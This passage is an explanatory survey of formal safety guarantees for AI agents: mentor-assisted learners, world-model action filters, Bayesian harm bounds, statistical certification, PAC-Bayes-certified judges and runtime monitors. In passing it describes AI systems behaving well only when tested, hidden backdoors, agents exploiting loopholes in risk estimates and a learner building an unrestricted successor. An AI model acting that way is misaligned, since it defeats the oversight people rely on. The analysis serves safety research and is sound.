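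They first prove that this assumption is not enough. Any algorithm that queries the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret that tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The construction divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern.

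With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and L = 1, a wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average. A learner that asks 1,000 times learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there. It will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result excludes such patternless mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the standard setting without catastrophes. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It acts on its own only if the mentor has recommended the same action for a sufficiently similar input; otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weighting limits how often the learner makes a mistake, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. For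 inputs with n numerical features, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor and factors that do not depend on T.

The total risk therefore tends to zero, but very slowly if there are many features. To halve the main term, T has to be eight times as large with one feature and about two million times as large with ten. The bound on the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring its other factors, this bound gives about 720,000 questions in a million rounds for ten features.

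### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A system can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore extend the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible actions, and measure the learner's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the learner is trapped in a state with permanently low reward when the mentor would have reached one with permanently high reward, its regret grows at every step.

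The earlier assumption about similar inputs now applies to transition probabilities. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar state, the distribution of the next state changes only slightly in total variation distance. These changes add up over the run, and each one can affect the reward at every later step, as in the simulation lemma. So the regret is at most about T times the total change, plus the reward the learner loses directly through its own mistakes. If the total change tends to zero, the average regret per step does too.

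Both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to a logarithm and other factors. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states, and they say the bounds are barely below T when n is large. With ten features (n) and a million steps (T), the expression is about 530,000. The proof shows that a learner can become self-sufficient without trying every dangerous action, but not that this happens within a useful time.

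### Making novelty unattractive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the assumption about similar states. Its Bayesian learner considers all computable environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the learner's predicted value falls to −1, and at random times so that the learner can discover good strategies.

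In the first T steps, the learner does noticeably worse than its best mentor only about T^(2/3) times. The safety result covers any event that a computer program can recognise. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length of the shortest such program in bits and C is a constant, the learner never causes the event on its own initiative before a mentor has caused it.

This is the same remedy as giving ruin a utility of −99, and it has a similar drawback. To cover events whose descriptions are 20 bits longer, L has to be about a million times as large, and the bound on how often a mentor has to take over for safety is proportional to L. If L is 1,000, γ is 0.99 and a program for the true environment takes 100 bits, the bound is about 6.9 million steps. The bound does not grow with T, but in a short deployment the mentor might have to take over at every step.

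The algorithm is also not computable, so it can only serve as a model for practical systems. It avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones, which may prevent it from achieving anything its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop it.

### What the mentor has to know

The results differ in what they require of the mentor.

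| Result | Requirement for the mentor | What the learner approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally, in every state | The optimal value, as γ approaches 1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Explores without causing harm | At least the mentor's value |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
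| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | The mentor's average reward |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never causes the harmful event | The best mentor's value, at almost all steps |

None of them needs a mentor who always acts optimally or can recognise every dangerous action. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without realising that it is dangerous. It is therefore easier for a mentor to demonstrate a safe action than for a supervisor to veto unsafe ones.

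But the mentor still has to know what the learner does not. If nobody knows whether b is a prize or a disaster, a cautious mentor will never choose it. Such a mentor fails Kosoy's requirement in the world where b is the prize. It meets the requirements of Plaut and colleagues, but their guarantee then allows the learner to miss the prize forever. A bold mentor who tries b takes the same risk the learner would.

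A pilot or a surgeon may know enough to support this kind of guarantee, because many people have flown aircraft and performed operations. It is much less clear who could advise an AI system that governs a society, since a major reform may have no precedent. For such a system, a guarantee relative to existing governments would be more realistic than one relative to the best possible policy, but it would permit the disasters that existing governments risk.

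Matching the mentor is reassuring only if the mentor is very safe over the whole period. A mentor with a one-in-a-thousand daily risk of catastrophe has about a 2.6% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a learner that does equally well will probably cause a catastrophe in that time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for it.

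The mentor must also handle situations the learner has created. An owner who always services worn machines on time may not know what to do with one that a learner has run for weeks. Kosoy's definition covers this case by requiring the mentor to be sane in every state, which is a lot to ask of a person. The learner, in turn, has to notice when it needs help. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues rely on a measure of similarity that never treats a dangerous new situation as a familiar one, and the 2025 paper describes reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem.

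Without a mentor, a learner could decline to act when an input is unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses this option for losses with no upper limit. A learner that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret. Cautious abstention makes the average regret approach zero if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. But no algorithm can succeed if every input is far from anything familiar, because the learner then has no safe way to find out when acting would be worthwhile. Abstention also has to be harmless, as it may be for a program that recommends treatments, but not for one landing an aircraft.

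## Weaker guarantees that block actions a world model cannot clear

Like a learner that abstains on unfamiliar inputs, a filter based on a world model gives up some reward to avoid harm. Another system proposes actions, and the filter passes only those whose predicted consequences are good enough. The filter doesn't have to find the best action, so it can offer a guarantee even where near-optimality is unachievable.

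### A floor under future welfare

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubted that near-optimal policies would be practical for a society, so *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* also defines a weaker kind of policy, which they call safe. In any state, every action the policy might take has to satisfy

Σ p(s′)V*(s′) ≥ ω

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here p(s′) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, V*(s′) is the highest welfare that any policy could still achieve from there, and ω is a floor that somebody chooses. They call a state destructive if no policy can reach ω from it. A safe policy doesn't have to come close to V* itself.

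To check an action, the filter uses the same sampled tree of possible futures as their near-optimal planner. The optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of V* in the next state. The floor therefore holds exactly when

Q*(s, a) ≥ γω + r(s, a)

The filter knows neither side exactly. Its estimate Q̂ is within some margin α of Q* with high probability, and the reward is at most the highest utility, U_max. It therefore passes an action only if

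Q̂(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max + α

The margin α has separate terms for errors in the model, the limited samples of futures and assessors, and the limited depth of the tree.

The system that proposes actions can be a black box, such as a policy built on a language model. Suppose it gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter blocks the third. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.625 and 0.375. Equation 10 in the paper's preprint mistakenly divides by 1 minus this sum, which would give 2.5 and 1.5. The error does not affect the safety theorem, which depends only on which actions keep a positive probability.

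### The margin for model error

With utilities between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a floor of 5 out of a possible 10, an action needs an estimate of at least 5.5 + α. Estimates cannot exceed 10, so no action passes unless α is at most 4.5. If we ignore sampling errors and limited depth, α is 200√(d/2) for small d, where d is the largest KL divergence between p and p̂ over all states and actions.

| Largest KL divergence | Margin α | Estimate needed to pass |
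|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.45 | 5.95 |
| 0.0001 | 1.41 | 6.91 |
| 0.001 | 4.47 | 9.97 |
| 0.01 | 14.1 | 19.6 |

The filter can pass an action only if the divergence is below about 0.001. This limit is about 8,000 times looser than the one for a near-optimal policy with a tolerance of 1, but at 0.001 an action needs an almost perfect estimate to pass. At 0.01 the margin exceeds the whole range of values, so the filter blocks every action. The proof unnecessarily doubles the effect of the model's error, as it does for the near-optimal planner. Without that factor of 2, the limit would be about 0.004.

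The rule is also strict about actions whose benefits come late. Because it allows for the highest possible reward today, an action with no immediate welfare needs an expected future value of 6.1 to pass, even with perfect estimates. A filter could avoid this by comparing only the future part of its estimate with γω, but its model would need to be almost as accurate.

If the model rules out something that can happen, d is infinite. The theorem still holds because a second inequality limits the model's share of the margin to 2ΔU/(1 − γ)², but that limit is 200 in this example. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that an inaccurate model will eventually make the filter block every action, which makes it useless.

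Underestimating d is more dangerous. If the true value is 0.001 and the user enters 0.00001, the filter uses a margin of 0.45. Its estimates may be wrong by up to 4.47, so unsafe actions can pass without warning.

The filter also takes a lot of computation to run. The theorem allows a tree of any size, because fewer samples only widen the margin. But even with a perfect model, two actions, δ = 0.05 and the whole society as assessors, keeping the margin down to 2 takes more than 10¹²⁰ simulator calls per decision.

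### What the floor permits

A safe policy can be useless. An owner who services a good machine every day earns nothing, but the machine stays good. The best achievable future value therefore stays at 8.47, and the filter allows the action every time, provided the margin is small.

A policy that meets the floor can also be destructive, because the floor applies only to an expected value. An action with an even chance of leading to a future worth 10 or 0 meets a floor of 5. In the machine example, running a worn machine leaves an expected best future value of 0.8 × 7.63, or 6.1. "Always run" therefore meets the floor at every step until the machine breaks, which it eventually does with certainty. The calculation assumes optimal actions from tomorrow on, but the black-box policy runs the worn machine again.

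A higher floor would prevent this. With ω = 7, running a worn machine is unsafe and servicing it is safe. But servicing is worth 7.63 and needs an estimate of 7.3 + α, so even an exactly right estimate passes only if α is below 0.33, which requires a KL divergence below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With a less accurate model, the owner may do nothing at all with a worn machine.

In general, an action that meets a floor of ω has at most a (10 − ω)/10 chance of leading to a future worth 0. Limiting this chance to 1% requires a floor of 9.9, which leaves room for a margin of only 0.09. The KL divergence then has to be below 4 × 10⁻⁷, about three times the limit for a near-optimal policy. So using the floor to rule out unlikely disasters removes most of the filter's advantage. If the best achievable value is below 9.9, as in the machine example, no action can meet the floor.

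When no action passes, the policy stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition does not imply their claim that the society is then, with high probability, not in a destructive state. For example, with a floor of 5, the filter may allow the owner to run a worn machine, which breaks with probability 0.2. Every action in the broken state fails the test, so the policy stops exactly when the machine is beyond repair.

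Stopping also has consequences. A machine can stand idle for a day, but if a government stops setting tax rates and budgets, the old ones stay in force or payments lapse. The theorem covers what happens next only if the model includes doing nothing as an action, and in that case the filter may block that action too.

The failure probability δ limits only the chance that any particular unsafe action passes. If a policy proposes 100 unsafe actions, the chance that at least one passes can be up to 100δ, and rescaling then gives all of the policy's probability to the actions that passed. Replacing δ with δ/100 corrects for this and increases the margin only slightly, but the risk still accumulates over repeated decisions.

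### A cautious choice among theories

The filter needs a single model and a bound on its error. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead consider many theories of how the world works, one of which is true. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability according to how well the theory predicted the data. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, where harm is any event that either happens or does not.

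They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the committee's highest estimate of harm would be a safe upper bound. When some theories are less plausible than others, the method has to weigh plausibility against danger. In this invented example, three theories disagree about one action.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
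|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

The posterior average of the chance of harm is about 6%, so a filter that used this average with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The cautious method uses the 40% estimate from theory C, which has the highest product, so it blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, this estimate is never too low once there is enough data. By then, the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, but its posterior times its chance of harm is at least as high. Its chance of harm must therefore be at least as high.

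The theorem does not give the amount of data needed for the bound to hold, so a user never knows whether it holds yet. If C is true but its posterior has temporarily fallen to 0.03, with A at 0.65 and B at 0.32, B has the highest product. The estimate is therefore 5%, although the true chance of harm is 40%.

### Data that depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions. Without independence, the true theory may never get the highest posterior. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

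This holds because 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory does not increase on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity of this kind has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If each of the three theories had a prior of one third, the posterior of the true one would therefore always stay above 1/60 (about 0.0167) with at least 95% probability.

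A first bound on the true chance of harm is therefore the largest product divided by (δ × the true theory's prior). In the example, the bound is 0.04/0.0167, or about 2.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The better bound ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the filter's margin.) If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest chance of harm under any kept theory is then an upper bound on the true chance of harm. With α = 0.01, the method keeps all three theories and the bound is 40%. With α = 0.2, it drops C and the bound falls to 5%, but the guarantee no longer applies.

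This δ covers all decisions together, however long the system runs, whereas in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter δ applies to each check of an action. The harm that the limit permits still adds up over many actions. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one harmful event is 93%.

### Theories that are missing or too alarming

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can go wrong when this assumption fails. If the only theories with positive prior probability are a 70% chance of heads and a 30% chance of heads, the system will swing forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

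The system can also underestimate a danger when the correct theory is missing from its list. If every theory on the list treats failures of the two power stations that share a cable as independent, more data can make the system more confident in a probability of double failure that is 100 times too low. Choosing the most cautious plausible theory does not help if all the plausible theories assume independence.

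A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it spreads the prior more thinly. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, and the true theory takes 100 bits. For 95% confidence, α then has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². At that threshold, almost any theory that predicts harm can block an action unless the data have practically ruled it out.

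Evidence eliminates some false theories quickly. If a worn machine breaks with probability 0.2 when run, each run reduces the odds of the theory that the rate is 0.1 by a factor of about e^0.044 on average. About 170 runs make that theory 2,000 times less likely relative to the true one. But if nobody has ever serviced a machine, running it provides no evidence against a theory that servicing destroys it. The filter may then block servicing forever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions could help.

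Recorded harm may also differ from actual harm. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another whether somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the method very probably keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper, before it has received any false records.

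### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward is the number of features it has from an unknown subset. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but the machine explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. High rewards are therefore dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

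There were 1,024 theories, one for each subset of features, and all started with the same prior. Each filter blocked arms whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, Bengio and colleagues compared the cautious filters with one that used the posterior average and one that knew the true theory.

With a low limit, the filter that knew the truth had almost no explosions, but with a limit of 10% even this filter had many. The filter for dependent data rejected almost every arm when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few arms when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed similarly to the posterior average, sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward and sometimes the reverse.

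Each theory's prior is 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.00005. In a separate test without filtering, larger values of α gave estimates that were high enough far more often than the theorem promises. But these estimates were usually too low for arms with a true explosion risk of 50%. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

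The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious filter to the posterior average at moderate settings. Its conditions are also favourable, since the true theory is on the list and a computer can update all 1,024 posteriors exactly. For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate the posteriors and search for cautious theories. They ask how to correct for the networks' errors and how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

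### Guaranteed safe AI

Both filters fit a broader research programme that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

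| Component | Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World model | One estimate p̂ with a bound on its error | Many theories, weighted by the evidence |
| Specification | Expected best achievable welfare of at least ω | Chance of a harmful event below a limit |
| Verifier | Sampled tree of futures with a safety margin | Highest chance of harm among plausible theories |

A specification in this sense must be something a system can satisfy completely. A reward without an upper limit does not qualify, because a system could always get more of it. Once a system has met a specification, it gains nothing by optimising further. This is an advantage over near-optimality for a learned reward, where optimisation tends to find the actions that the reward model overrates. But a filter faces a related problem if the agent it supervises searches for high-reward actions and the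 filter wrongly passes some of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its restrictions within a day of its release. A developer can hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system that can recognise tests could behave well only during them. In each case the failure occurs on inputs that the tests did not represent, so passing many tests may be weak evidence that the system will not fail in this way.

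They compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with better theory the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but engineers can measure a bridge's loads and materials much better than anyone can measure how a society will react to a policy.

The approach is practical partly because it can treat the AI system itself as a black box. Finding a proof of safety may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose to have AI systems write the proofs, and perhaps large parts of the world models as well. Progress in AI would then also make verification easier, but developers would still need evidence that the model describes the world correctly, since the proof checker tests only whether the conclusion follows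 from the premises.

The programme covers guarantees of very different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues accept estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, but they say that strong guarantees need more. At a minimum, the verifier must show how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked. A bound that is never below the true probability of failure would be better. The theorem for independent data provides neither, because the user doesn't know when its bound begins to hold.

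### The dispute over the world model

The obvious objection to the programme is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues raise it themselves and give several replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 37%. Guaranteeing 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, and evidence that the model's error rate is that low. Including uncertainty keeps the guarantee from overstating safety, but it can also make the guarantee too weak to be useful, just as a filter with too large a margin blocks every action.

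The same difficulty arises with human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier could check all of them. This keeps the model understandable and avoids false precision. But if the list includes a pedestrian stepping in front of the car at any moment, only a car that does not move will pass. A useful model has to exclude some behaviour, and the guarantee no longer holds if a person does something the model excludes.

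They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The theorem that competent agents reveal the transition probabilities of their environment partly supports this argument. But such an agent may have large relative errors about rare events. It also needs to understand only the plan it carries out, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful consequence of every action it approves. A system can cause a disaster because neither it nor its developers foresaw a side effect.

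Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The comparison with testing is fair, since testing relies on future inputs resembling the test inputs. Explicit assumptions are also easier to criticise and monitor. But it remains unclear whether anyone can justify the assumptions a particular guarantee needs, and a formal proof may give people more confidence in a system than the accuracy of its world model warrants.

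Bengio co-authored both papers, and Bengio and colleagues say it is an open question whether and how the programme can be realised. The objection seems strongest for the case Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider, in which an AI system governs a society.

A broader group of researchers has since included verification among its priorities. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises proposals that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference. It defines verification as giving "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so verification does not have to be a proof. It treats verification as one layer of protection alongside risk assessment before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It also calls for better quantitative risk assessment, which it describes as an important open research area, to reduce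 the need for large safety margins. Large margins cause the two filters to reject useful actions.

Some applications need a much smaller world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Such guarantees concern what a device does, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how a society will respond. They still depend on the specification, since a synthesiser that blocks a list of known pathogens may produce a dangerous one not on the list.

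One proposal for a self-driving car combines a formal specification for a defined set of road and weather conditions with monitors that check during the journey whether those conditions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The designers decide in advance what the car does when its main model no longer applies, and they have to verify the backup as well.

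## Certifying a fixed policy by testing it

Designers can also test a policy without a model of the world. They freeze the policy, run it on randomly drawn test cases and count the failures. If later cases come from the same distribution as the tests, they can use the count to put an upper bound on the policy's failure rate in use. They don't need to know the transition probabilities or how the policy works, as long as they can recognise a failure.

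### Counting failures

Suppose an owner wants to show that a maintenance policy breaks fewer than 1% of machines in their first year. The owner picks n machines at random, applies the policy to each for a year, and none of them breaks. If the true failure rate were p or higher, the chance of such a clean result would be at most

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

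n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so showing that the policy's failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Here δ is the probability, over the random draw of test cases, that the guarantee is wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 clean runs for the 1% target, because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as possible, whereas the outcomes of a policy that rarely fails hardly vary. The number of runs in the direct calculation grows as 1/p instead of 1/p², but it is still large for rare disasters. If each test takes an hour, three million tests take 342 years of running time, although many can run in parallel.

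If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound. After x failures in n runs, the upper limit is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

where the sum runs from k = 0 to x and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 for the upper limit and finds the lower limit in the same way, from the chance of x or more failures. With two failures in 300 runs, the 95% interval is from 0.08% to 2.4%.

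| Failures observed | Runs to show a rate below 1% | Runs to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 773 | 7.8 million |

The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 has two chances to pass, which raises the error probability above 5%.

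Repairing the policy between tests causes the same problem. Suppose a developer tests a version on 300 fresh cases, changes it if anything fails, and tests again. If every version has a failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten passes. The developer can correct for this by giving the test of version t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), as for a planner with no set end. The tenth version then needs about 770 clean runs.

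### What a failure rate leaves out

The bound limits how often the policy fails, regardless of how much better another policy could do. A policy that services a good machine every day will pass any test for breakdowns but earns nothing, while the optimal policy at γ = 0.5 runs every machine until it breaks and would fail the test. If the testers also record the total reward of each run, they can put a lower bound on the policy's value, but they still don't know the best achievable value.

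Even comparing a few alternatives can take a lot of testing. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how well language-model agents recover from failures, runs each possible next action many times from the same point and uses Hoeffding's inequality to certify the best one. On artificial data where the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action produced a valid certificate 97.9% of the time. With a lead of 6 points, even 512 runs per action did so less than 0.1% of the time. Real differences between recovery actions are typically 5 to 10 points, so a certificate would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action.

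### The chance of a harmful answer

A language model's answer to a fixed prompt is random, because the model picks each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution. Testers can therefore draw many answers to one prompt, have a classifier label them as harmful or harmless, and use the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the lower limit is usually zero, because harmful answers are too rare to turn up in the sample.

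They obtain better lower limits by using the exact probability that a language model computes for every token it might produce next. Testers of a physical machine have no such probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers that a search finds is a lower limit on the total chance of harm. This limit holds with certainty instead of with probability 1 − δ, however the search found the answers. The classifier must also treat every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful, so the search can stop at such a beginning and count the probability of all its continuations at once.

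To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. They then extend the partial answers that are fairly probable and whose activations point in the harmful direction. If this guide is poor, the search finds less and the limit is weaker but still correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, how to make an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of a harmful answer ran from 0 to about 0.05. At its most successful setting, the guided search proved that this chance was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Random sampling would need about five million answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer at that rate.

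A lower limit on the probability of harm can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. The two limits in this experiment differ by a factor of about 80,000, and the search does not reduce the upper one. A search could in principle add up harmless answers, but it would have to find nearly all of them to show that the probability of harm is small. The classifier was a list of three chemicals, so an answer could count as harmful just for naming one of them. Each limit applies to a single prompt, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

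### Using the same data for training and certification

So far, the test cases have had to be separate from the training data. A PAC-Bayes bound lets developers use the same cases for training and testing. The earlier correction for M candidate rules gave each one a failure probability of δ/M, but the shares don't have to be equal. If the developers assign each candidate a prior probability before they see the data, a candidate with a higher prior gets a larger share of δ and needs less evidence.

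The general bound also covers a rule drawn at random from a distribution Q that the developers choose after training. Let P be the prior, R̂ the average error on the n training cases and R the expected error on new cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training cases, every Q satisfies

KL(R̂‖R) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)]/n

The left-hand side is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities R̂ and R. The bound weakens as training moves Q further from the prior.

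Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply PAC-Bayes bounds to robots. They treat a whole environment, such as a room with obstacles, as one case, and the cost of a run in that environment as the error. This turns the control problem into supervised learning. The bound allows actions to influence later states and mistakes to compound within a run, because the cost of the run includes these effects. Only the environments have to be independent draws from one distribution. The training procedure minimises the upper bound on expected cost in new environments. Majumdar and colleagues used it in simulation to avoid obstacles and grasp objects, and also on a small drone flying through obstacle courses.

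These bounds suit robotics because engineers can often generate thousands of similar environments in a simulator and define the loss precisely. The bound applies only to the simulator's distribution of environments, so a drone tested in simulation may still do worse in real rooms.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify judges, which are language models that label another model's answers safe or unsafe. The prior gives more weight to judges whose difference from an existing judge can be written in fewer bits. A change of b bits contributes roughly b × ln 2 to the bound, so Lamb and colleagues restrict training to very small changes and then compress them. In the most extreme case, the change to a judge with 8 billion parameters takes only 80 bits.

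With 792 examples and δ = 0.05, an 80-bit change that makes no errors has a certified error rate of about 8%. Holding back half of those examples and testing the judge on them would give a bound of 0.8% if it made no errors. A separate test gives a much tighter bound here, but it leaves fewer examples for training.

Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four data sets with between 792 and about 300,000 examples. On the largest set, their most compact method gave certified error rates of 17% to 23%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of additional weights, gave only the trivial bound of 100%, because its changes take 0.8 million to 28 million bits to store. The compact judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges.

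These certificates are close to the judges' actual error rates, but a judge that may be wrong one time in five is a weak safeguard. The error rate also combines missed harm and false alarms. If only 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe has an error rate of 5% and misses all the harm.

The existing judge must also be independent of the examples used for certification. This may be hard to establish for public data sets, since the judge's developers could have trained it on them.

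### Monitors for agents

An agent that uses tools or controls a vehicle may need a check at every step. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, the monitor estimates how often each combination of features follows another. It then calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state and intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold.

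This approach brings back a world model, although a small one, and the problem of errors that grow over time. The PAC condition requires a minimum number of visits to each state, proportional to the square of a factor that measures how strongly errors in single transitions affect the long-run probability. For driving, Wang and colleagues put this factor at 10⁷ to 10⁸, because a car's features usually stay the same from one tenth of a second to the next. For a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the condition requires more than 10¹⁵ visits per state, or over three million years of driving. They recorded 30 runs per driving scenario, which they say is deliberately far below what certification needs.

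Their evidence is therefore experimental. In the driving simulator, the monitor gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that raised no false alarms. In simulated household tasks, warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without the monitor. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The monitor seems useful, but the PAC theorem doesn't explain why it worked with so little data.

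*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) starts from tests of individual tools. For example, if an agent relies on a program that removes personal data from documents, an engineer runs the program on labelled examples and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its failure rate. A monitor then combines such limits into a bound on the chance that a sequence of actions breaks a security rule.

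The difficult step is combining the limits without assuming that failures are independent, since two filters may fail on the same documents. In an example from the paper, one message has a 45% chance of containing confidential information and another has a 25% chance. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let both through, although the chance that at least one is confidential may be as high as 70%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues find the worst case over all possible correlations. The exact calculation grows exponentially, so they use a faster approximation that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it.

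Their bound assumes that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail, and they leave testing this assumption to others. The assumption seems strong for a filter that reads text written by strangers.

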